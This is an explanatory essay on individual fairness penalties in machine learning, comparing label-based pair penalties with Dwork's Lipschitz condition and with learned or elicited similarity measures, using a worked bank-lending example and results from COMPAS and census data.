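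Past decisions also determine who has a label. The bank has repayment records for its borrowers but not for the people it turned away. If it used to lend only to the safest few applicants in group b, its records for that group cover unusually safe people, and the refused applicants appear in no pair. In policing, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes a loop in which more police in an area leads to more recorded crime there, which then seems to justify sending more police. Predictive policing algorithms have produced this loop even when the historical crime data were random.

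*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* distinguishes label bias from label noise, which is error that isn't tied to a group, and cites evidence that models tolerate noise but are sensitive to even modest bias. Both cause problems for the individual penalty. Chance variation in outcomes acts like noise, and it alone produced a penalty of 1.74 for a model that was exactly right.

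The prediction loss uses the same labels, so it inherits the same bias. But only the fairness penalty is meant to make the model fair, so a bank might well present a low penalty as evidence that its model is fair.

### When the groups repay at different rates

Now suppose the labels are accurate and the model is exactly right again, but the groups contain different proportions of reliable borrowers. Of the 400 people in group a, 300 have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 100 have a 0.1 chance. Of the 400 in group b, 100 have a 0.9 chance and 300 have a 0.1 chance.

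| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 280 | 120 |
| Defaulters | 120 | 280 |
| Average score of repayers | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Repayers approved at a threshold of 0.5 | 96% | 75% |
| Defaulters approved at a threshold of 0.5 | 25% | 4% |

The scores are calibrated within each group, so the share of people who repay at each score equals that score. People with the same chance of repaying also get the same score, regardless of group. Yet repayers in group b have lower scores on average than repayers in group a, because a larger share of them were unlikely to repay (30 of 120, compared with 10 of 280). The individual penalty penalizes the model for this gap.

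A shared model can close the gap only by giving reliable and unreliable borrowers the same score. With separate models, the bank could instead score reliable borrowers in group b higher than equally reliable borrowers in group a, and make similar adjustments for the rest. This would bring the scores of people with the same label closer together by increasing the difference in scores between people who are equally likely to repay.

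Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Let β be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its repayers and s₀ the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals the base rate:

β s₁ + (1 − β) s₀ = β

Rearranging gives

β / (1 − β) = s₀ / (1 − s₁)

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, so is the right-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0. An approximate version also holds, in which scores can nearly meet all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A very small individual penalty forces the groups' average probabilities within each label close together, at least for labels that aren't rare, so the probabilities generally can't also be calibrated when base rates differ.

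This mathematics was behind the best-known dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk tool whose records Berk and colleagues used. The news organisation ProPublica analysed 7,214 defendants, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives its figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. ProPublica had compared people with the same outcome, as the individual penalty does, while Northpointe had compared people with the same prediction.

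Those who favour calibration can point out that without it, a loan officer has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. For example, a score of 0.7 might mean an 80% chance of repaying in one group and a 60% chance in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disagrees that calibration is all there is to fairness, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

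A bank whose groups of borrowers have different base rates has to decide whether to use the individual penalty. The penalty is the same whatever causes the lower scores of repayers in group b, but the case for using it is stronger if the bank thinks those scores come from poor data about them, and weaker if it thinks they reflect real differences in risk.

### How far this is from Dwork's condition

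Dwork and colleagues' condition applies to every pair of people and limits how differently they can be treated based on the distance between them. Suppose Carla, in group b, has five years in her job and one missed payment, like Ana, but defaulted. Under most sensible distance measures the two are almost identical, so Dwork's condition would require almost identical treatment. The individual penalty has no term for this pair because their labels differ.

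This omission does little harm with one shared linear model, because Ana and Carla have the same features and so get the same logit. More generally, two people's logits can differ by no more than the length of the weight vector times the distance between their feature vectors. Any linear model therefore satisfies a Lipschitz condition with or without a fairness penalty, though nobody has checked whether the distance it uses is fair. This bound doesn't apply when two people are scored by separate models. Ana could then get 1.2 and Carla −0.5, and the penalty would not change.

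The penalty also omits pairs from the same group, but it still limits their differences indirectly. The average squared difference across groups includes the variance within each group, so the average squared difference within a group is at most twice the average across groups.

Averaging over pairs is a more serious weakness. Suppose each group has 1,000 repayers, all with a logit of 2 except one person in group b with a logit of −3. That person is 5 points below every repayer in group a, but the squared difference averaged over all million pairs is only 0.025. The average would be the same if every repayer in group b had scored about 0.16 lower than those in group a. Dwork's condition applies to each pair separately, so if the distances between these people were small, the model would violate it for all 1,000 pairs that include this person and a repayer in group a.

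In its exact form, though, Dwork's condition can be as restrictive as requiring the penalty to be zero. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if people's features vary continuously without gaps, a yes-or-no rule can meet the condition only by giving everyone the same answer, because any cut-off separates two nearly identical people. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the classifier assign probabilities instead of fixed decisions. Berk and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem with labels by using a penalty that doesn't have to reach zero.

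### Treating like cases alike

Philosophers have long worried that "treat like cases alike" is an empty rule because, as Binns explains, it doesn't specify how to compare two cases. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, turns this worry into several objections to Dwork's approach, some of which also apply to the label rule.

One objection, which Speicher and colleagues also raised, is that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. A university could reject every applicant, or the makers of a risk tool could raise everybody's score by the same amount for no reason, and similar people would still get similar treatment. Fleisher knows of no reply that preserves similar treatment as a full definition of fairness. Berk and colleagues don't need such a reply, because they add their penalty to a prediction loss. Rejecting everyone or raising every score would make the predictions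 worse and increase that loss, so training would work against it unless the fairness weight were very large.

Fleisher's objection about moral judgement is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which differences between people may count before anyone can measure similarity. Fleisher imagines a university where racism among staff and students damages Black students' results. A system that selects applicants likely to succeed will then prefer white applicants, and its predictions may be accurate. Under the label rule, a Black student who failed because of this treatment isn't similar to a white student of equal ability who graduated, so the penalty excludes the pair.

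Fleisher criticizes another family of methods, which require that people with more merit never do worse than people with less. Oppressive social structures affect who has merit, Fleisher argues, so these methods are likely to reproduce the bias they should reduce. The same criticism applies to Berk and colleagues, who also treat the label as a measure of merit.

Dwork's version at least allows some corrections. Binns gives the example of a college that believes adversity lowers the entrance test scores of applicants from one group by 100 points on average. The college can set the distance so that a score of 1,500 in that group counts as similar to 1,600 in the other. A label of "repaid" or "defaulted" can't be adjusted by degrees, though a bank could change individual labels or weights if it had evidence that they were wrong.

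The label rule does better against the critique in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024). Eva asks where the similarity measure should come from. If a second algorithm works out which features matter, someone has to check that this algorithm is fair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition requires another similarity measure, which starts a regress. Several equally accurate algorithms may also give quite different measures, with no principled way to choose between them. Human judges might help, but as Fleisher argues, their biases can be systematic, in which case averaging over more judges won't remove them. The label rule needs neither a second algorithm nor a panel of judges, though it can still inherit human bias if people produced the labels.

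Eva's own proposal, base rate tracking, compares groups. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The model in the table above satisfies it because each group's average score equals its base rate, 0.7 for one group and 0.3 for the other. Eva notes that the criterion is incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases, so a bank could not adopt it and also drive the individual penalty to zero.

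Eva argues that groups have a statistical structure that individuals lack, which helps explain the trouble with labels. The base rate of a large group is a fairly stable measure of how its members tend to behave, but the base rate of a group of one is just that person's label, either 0 or 1. Berk and colleagues' rule in effect compares people by their labels, which are mostly luck when the outcome is hard to predict.

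### Individual fairness or strict equalized odds?

Benítez-Peña and colleagues, like most writers on individual fairness, define similarity by people's non-sensitive features. By that definition, Berk and colleagues' penalty should not be called individual fairness, because features affect it only through the scores. The penalty rests on the same moral assumption as equalized odds.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) spells out that assumption, starting from equality of opportunity, the idea that people's prospects should depend on their effort and not on their circumstances. Equalized odds follows if the label measures what a person's effort deserves. Anyone who uses equalized odds on this basis therefore treats everyone with the same label as morally equivalent, and the paper argues that they should first check whether that holds in the case at hand. The same warning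 applies to the individual penalty, which relies on this equivalence for every pair.

Equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the label is known. If both labels occur in both groups, a zero individual penalty is stricter, because it requires everyone with the same label to get the same score, regardless of job history or missed payments. This implies equalized odds at every threshold, but the converse is false. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 in two identical groups, equalized odds holds exactly while the penalty is 1.74.

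Ben-David and colleagues propose a test that still gives an argument for the word "individual". The test is based on comparative justice, which concerns how people fare relative to one another. A fairness notion is individual if every violation can be proved by pointing to a small, fixed number of people, whoever else is in the data. Equalized odds fails, because adding one person can turn a fair classifier into an unfair one or the reverse. The rule that same-label cross pairs must have equal logits passes, because Ana and Ben are enough to prove a violation and adding more borrowers cannot undo it.

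A limit on the average penalty fails the same test. If the bank promises to keep the average below 0.1, Ana and Ben can't prove it broke the promise, because enough other pairs with close scores would bring the average back under the limit. The bank is therefore minimising a population statistic, even though the rule is about individuals.

Ben-David and colleagues add that a useful individual notion should identify who has been mistreated. The penalty doesn't do this, and training can reduce the penalty equally well by lowering Ana's score or raising Ben's. They describe a comparable case in which a classifier accepts one of several similar applicants and rejects the rest. Rejecting the accepted applicant too makes the classifier fair, but it harms that applicant without helping anyone else.

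In their opening example, a university rejects an applicant who then earns a degree with distinction elsewhere. The later success may show only that the university made a mistake. The charge of unfairness is more convincing if the university accepted the applicant's friend from the same school with lower grades. Under the label rule, Ben's evidence is that he and Ana both repaid. Like the degree, repayment came after the decision, so the bank can answer that it had no way of knowing about it when he applied. Ben would have a stronger complaint if the bank had given the loan to a borrower from group a with the same record as his, two years in the job and two missed payments.

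## Other ways to decide who is comparable

A shared label is only one possible reason to compare two people. Other researchers learn a distance from examples, ask people who is comparable, or look for applicants with similar files. Many of them penalise differences in prediction much as Berk and colleagues do, so their methods differ mainly in which pairs they compare.

Suppose the bank adds income to its files. Dan, from group a, earns $60,000, and Ellen, from group b, earns $40,000. Their files are otherwise identical, and both repaid their loans. If the model adds 0.05 to the logit for every $1,000 of income, Dan scores 1 point higher than Ellen. The individual penalty counts this gap in full because Dan and Ellen have the same label. A banker who thinks income is a good reason to score people differently would leave the pair out of the penalty.

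### One formula, many graphs

The general form of the penalty is

Σ_{i<j} W_ij (z_i − z_j)²

The sum covers each pair of people once, and the nonnegative number W_ij sets how much the pair counts. W_ij is separate from the model's weights w. For the individual penalty, W_ij is 1 / (n_a n_b) for same-label cross pairs and 0 for all others.

We can picture the people as dots, with a line between any two whose W_ij is positive. This is a weighted graph. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the total weight of the lines at person i. The matrix L = D − W is called the graph Laplacian, and expanding the squares gives

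Σ_{i<j} W_ij (z_i − z_j)² = zᵀDz − zᵀWz = zᵀLz

Zhao and Ng (2026) use this identity in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* to compare two fairness penalties. The earlier repayers have logits of 3 and 1 in group a and 2 and 2 in group b, and each of the four lines has a weight of 1/4. Then zᵀDz is 9 and zᵀWz is 8, so the penalty is 1, as before.

This sum is convex in the logits for any fixed, nonnegative weights, and the earlier convexity proof for linear models also applies, with M = XᵀLX. With a negative weight, a larger gap between a pair's logits would lower the loss.

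When the fairness weight λ is very large, the penalty pushes any two people connected by a chain of lines in the graph towards the same logit, because it is zero only if all such pairs have equal logits. Under the label rule, the repayers form one cluster and the defaulters another. A graph of similar files may instead connect everybody, because Ana resembles someone who resembles someone else, and so on down to the riskiest applicant. The penalty then pushes everyone towards a single score, even though Ana and the riskiest applicant are not alike.

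### Distances learned from examples

Dwork and colleagues left the choice of distance to society or a regulator. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, estimate it from examples. Their squared distance has the form

d²(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀK(x − x′)

where K is a positive semidefinite matrix that sets how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. If K gives income no weight, the distance between Dan and Ellen is zero. The bank could turn such a distance into pair weights with a formula like W_ij = exp(−d²), which is 1 for identical people and close to 0 for very different ones.

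One of their two methods, FACE, needs sets of examples that people agree are comparable. On the assumption that the members of a set differ mainly in sensitive ways, FACE finds the directions in which they vary most and removes those directions from the distance. They tried FACE on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, using 1,200 popular baby names as the comparable set. Under the ordinary distance, the embeddings had seven unwanted associations, such as a closer link between pleasant words and European American names than between pleasant words and African American names. With the learned distance, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant, while harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained.

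First names suit this method because almost nothing about a name should matter to an employer. The method is harder to apply to borrowers. If the bank supplied a set of people who had all repaid, and they varied most in income, FACE would remove income from the distance even if income helped to predict repayment.

The other method, EXPLORE, needs pairs that someone has marked as comparable or not. It models the probability that a pair is marked comparable as 2σ(−d²), where d is the distance between the two items. This probability is 1 when d is zero, 0.54 when d² is 1 and 0.09 when d² is 3. EXPLORE is more robust to inconsistent examples, but FACE makes better use of large, uniform sets.

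For a test on the Adult census data, Mukherjee and colleagues used the labels to mark pairs. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both were above or both below the $50,000 income threshold, and any two people on opposite sides of it as incomparable. This is nearly Berk and colleagues' rule, but here the labels only help to estimate a distance between feature lists. In the bank's case, Dan and Ellen would be a comparable pair. But if repayers usually earn more than defaulters, the incomparable pairs would lead the method to give weight to income, and Dan and Ellen could still end up far apart. Ana and Carla would be at distance zero because their files are identical, even though their outcomes differ.

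They then trained a classifier with SenSR, a method that keeps the prediction loss low even when each person is replaced by a similar one who is harder to classify. Without gender as a feature, the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 0.066, compared with 0.179 for an ordinary classifier. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. However, SenSR with an earlier distance had a gap of 0.068 and the same accuracy, so very little of the improvement came from the new distance.

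### Asking which of two people is more alike

An expert may struggle to say how far apart two applicants are, but find it easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn K from answers to such questions. They assume that the chance of an expert choosing j over k as more similar to i is

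1 / (1 + e^(d²(i,j) − d²(i,k)))

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert chooses the nearer person 88% of the time, so the method allows for mistakes. It also assumes that K has low rank, meaning that only a few combinations of features matter to the experts.

Fitting K this way is not a convex problem. Olson and colleagues therefore first compute a rough estimate that is close enough to the answer for gradient descent to work. They prove that the final error shrinks as the number of people grows. The bank's training problem is still convex, because K is fixed by the time training starts.

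The experiments used simulated answers generated from a known K. The artificial datasets had 120 people, and the simulation generated answers to half of all possible questions, or about 840,000. An expert who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 2,300 hours. A bank would have to find out how well the method works with far fewer answers.

The learned matrices came close to the true ones. Olson and colleagues also trained neural networks to be fair under the learned distance and checked them under the true one. They replaced each person with a similar but harder case, divided the new prediction loss by the original, and averaged these ratios. On five datasets, the average ratios under the two distances differed by at most 0.6%. But all the averages were within 1% of 1, and a network that gave everyone the same score would have a ratio of exactly 1 under any distance. The agreement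 is therefore weak evidence that the learned distance is good enough.

Whether this method would bring Dan's and Ellen's scores together depends on the experts' answers, not on the pair's repayment records. If the experts ignore income when they answer, K won't reflect income either, and the bank will treat Dan and Ellen as identical.

### Judging who is equally deserving

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) replaces a human-specified distance with a fairness graph, which connects pairs of people whom judges consider equally deserving. The judges can compare people directly or sort them into classes. When groups are too different to compare, the judges rank people within each group, and the method connects people at the same level of their own group's ranking.

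Their penalty applies to a new set of features instead of the logits. Each person's features x become a shorter list r = Vᵀx, and the method chooses V to minimise

(1 − γ) Σ W^X_ij ‖r_i − r_j‖² + γ Σ W^F_ij ‖r_i − r_j‖²

W^X connects people with similar files, W^F is the fairness graph, and γ sets the balance between them. A constraint on V rules out the solution in which everyone gets the same r. A standard eigenvector calculation gives the best V, and an ordinary logistic regression then makes predictions from r. The regression can still put large weights on small differences in r, so two connected people may get quite different logits.

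To predict which American communities were violent, Lahoti and colleagues based their judgements of which communities were comparable on residents' safety ratings of one to five stars, available for about 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 communities. They measured consistency as 1 minus the average difference in prediction between connected communities. On communities held out of training, consistency was 68% with all the available ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. Accuracy fell somewhat because the ratings often disagreed with the recorded crime labels. The researchers acknowledge that residents may see their own neighbourhoods too favourably.

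For the COMPAS data, they ranked Black defendants and other defendants separately by the tool's own risk scores and connected people at the same level. This assumes that people with the same rank in their groups deserve the same treatment, whatever their actual risks. If the bank ranked applicants by income within each group, and Dan and Ellen each had their group's median income, the graph would connect them even if Ellen had defaulted. It would not connect Ellen to someone in group a who also earned $40,000, because that person would rank lower in group a than Ellen does in group b.

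In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) asked 43 undergraduates which pairs of COMPAS defendants a fair model should treat equally. Each student judged 50 random pairs, seeing each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. For each student, an algorithm then looked for the most accurate model whose predicted probabilities differed by no more than a limit γ between the two defendants in every pair the student had chosen.

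The students' views of fairness led to very different error rates. With γ = 0.3, the rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points even among students who had each chosen about 16 constraints. Error had a correlation of 0.69 with the total number of constraints, but only 0.49 with the number that joined people with different outcomes. The label rule leaves out exactly those pairs, and the weaker correlation suggests that they are not the main reason some views raise error more than others. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for all the difficulty. The students had no personal stake in the tool, so the study shows that the method can work but doesn't show what defendants would consider fair.

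These are limits on probabilities, but the bank could use the same judgements in a convex penalty on logits. If 30 of the 43 students thought Dan and Ellen should be treated equally, W_ij could be 30/43, or about 0.7. Jung and colleagues' framework also lets a judge say that Ellen should do at least as well as Dan. A squared difference can't express this because it is the same whichever score is higher. A penalty that squares the gap only when Dan's score is higher would express it, and is also convex.

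### Pairs chosen by an expert

Paired consistency is the method closest to Berk and colleagues' in its use of pairs. In *Paired-Consistency*, Horesh, Haas and colleagues (2019) ask an expert for pairs of people who differ in some protected respect but deserve a similar prediction. They add the squared difference between the model's outputs for the two people in each pair, averaged over the pairs, to the loss of a logistic regression. This penalty isn't convex if the outputs are probabilities, but it would be if they were logits. The data don't need to record the protected attribute, because only the expert has to recognise it.

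They tested the idea on census records without a human expert. A program picked 3,062 pairs of people who were at least ten years apart in age but similar in every other feature, regardless of their income labels. The logistic regression results follow. Consistency is the share of pairs that got the same predicted class.

| Pairs used in training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 91.2% |
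| 100 | 75.9% | 70.5% |
| 500 | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| 3,062 | 82.4% | 92.7% |

Using 500 pairs lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and left consistency the same as without a penalty. With 100 pairs, the model did worse on both measures. These results give little support to Horesh and colleagues' conclusion that several hundred pairs are enough for most of the benefit. A small set of pairs can push the weights in an arbitrary direction, so the small samples of cross pairs that Berk and colleagues used also call for caution. The method worked better for decision trees, where consistency rose from 97.6% to 100% with no loss of accuracy.

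A program like theirs would not pair Dan with Ellen, because their incomes differ. A human expert might pair them, for example because they believe people in group b earn less for the same work and are just as careful with money.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

If no judgements are available, the bank can connect people with similar files. Zhao and Ng set W_ij = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²) for people within a chosen distance of each other and 0 for everyone else, so the closest pairs get the most weight. This needs no labels or experts, but it assumes that distance in the features reflects what matters for the decision.

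They compare the usual penalty on pairs with one that first averages over the neighbours. For person i, let P_ij be W_ij divided by the total weight of i's lines, with i included among the neighbours. The residual is

r_i = f_i − Σ_j P_ij f_j

where f is the model's prediction, and the penalty is the average of r_i². If someone has a prediction of 2 and two equally close neighbours have 0 and 4, the residual is zero, although each neighbour is 2 away. Differences can cancel here, as they do in the group penalty. In return, the residual belongs to one person, so the bank can see whose score is out of line.

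On Adult, the cancellation made little difference. Zhao and Ng compared the two penalties at settings where they were about equally strict. With the pairwise penalty, 18.0% of people had a predicted probability more than 0.005 from their neighbours' average, compared with 18.1% with the residual penalty. Balanced accuracy was 73.5% and 73.7% respectively. In the regression tasks, the pairwise penalty often reduced accuracy more. The strongest residual penalty also reduced the average difference between neighbours' probabilities, by 25% on Adult and 68% on COMPAS, so the improvement was not just an effect of cancellation.

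A person with no neighbours automatically has a residual of zero. This was true of 1.5% of people in the Adult test data and about a quarter of those in a small medical dataset. A person's residual can also change when their neighbours change, even if their own score doesn't.

Dan and Ellen would be neighbours only if the bank treated $20,000 as a small difference. Zhao and Ng's data preparation could change this, because it removes the directions in which the groups' average features differ. If the groups differed on average only in income, it would remove income and make Dan and Ellen identical. Zhao and Ng also train the model on the reduced features, so it would give the two the same score even without a penalty.

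### From the average pair to the worst one

All the squared penalties above can hide one badly treated person among thousands of close pairs. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) penalises a worst case instead. An adversary may replace each person x with a different person x′, as long as the average distance moved is at most ε. The penalty is the largest average change in the model's output that the adversary can cause. This is called a transport problem because it involves moving a population a limited average distance.

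For each person in a training batch, the method searches for a replacement that maximizes the change in the model's output minus a penalty for distance from that person. It then adjusts the model to shrink those changes. The replacements need not be real applicants, so the method can find unfair treatment that doesn't appear in any pair of applicants in the data.

If the penalty is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/τ of people have a possible counterpart within ε whose output differs from theirs by τ or more. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 10% of people. This is stronger than a limit on an average over existing pairs, but it still allows exceptions. Yurochkin and Sun also prove that the penalty measured on a large sample is close to its value for the whole population. In a neural network, though, the search for the worst replacement can miss it, which makes the measured penalty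 too low.

The worst-case method was tested on a classifier for toxic online comments, which tended to flag comments that merely mentioned certain identities. One of the methods it was compared with, counterfactual logit pairing, is closely related to the individual penalty. It changes a word such as "gay" to "straight" and penalises the difference in logits between the two versions. Prediction consistency, which measures how often the classification stays the same after such changes, was 62% for the ordinary classifier, 76% with logit pairing and 77% with the worst-case method. Balanced accuracy was 80.7%, 79.5% and 79.1%, respectively. The difference between the two fairness methods is well within the variation between runs, so simple pairs did about as well here as a search for the worst case.

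Logit pairing would not affect Dan's and Ellen's scores. It would compare Dan with a version of himself from group b who still earned $60,000, and a shared model that doesn't use the group already gives both versions of Dan the same score.

For a linear model, the bank can calculate the worst case exactly. If K is invertible, the largest possible gap in logits between two people at distance ε or less is

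ε √(wᵀK⁻¹w)

This is convex in w, so the bank can limit it during training and the training problem stays convex. The limit then holds for every possible applicant, not just for most people or for those in the files. This limit is Dwork and colleagues' condition applied to logits.

Suppose income is the only feature and K treats a difference of $20,000 as a distance of 1. If the model's weight on income is 0.05 per $1,000, the largest gap at that distance is 1, which is the gap between Dan and Ellen. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, the bank would have to halve the weight. If K did not count income differences, it would not be invertible and the formula would no longer apply. Any nonzero weight on income would then allow unlimited gaps between people at distance zero, so the bank would have to set the weight to zero and give Dan and Ellen the same score.

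Neural networks have no such simple formula, but certified training can still give a guarantee. It calculates the range of values each layer could produce across a range of similar inputs, and trains the network to keep the final range narrow. The calculated range always contains the true one but may be much wider. Suppose two units both output x, and the logit is the first minus the second. The logit is always zero, but if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the method treats the units separately, it calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training then restricts the network more than fairness requires, which can reduce accuracy. The guarantee also covers only people who are similar under the chosen distance, so if a $20,000 difference in income puts Dan and Ellen outside that range, a certified network may still score them far apart.
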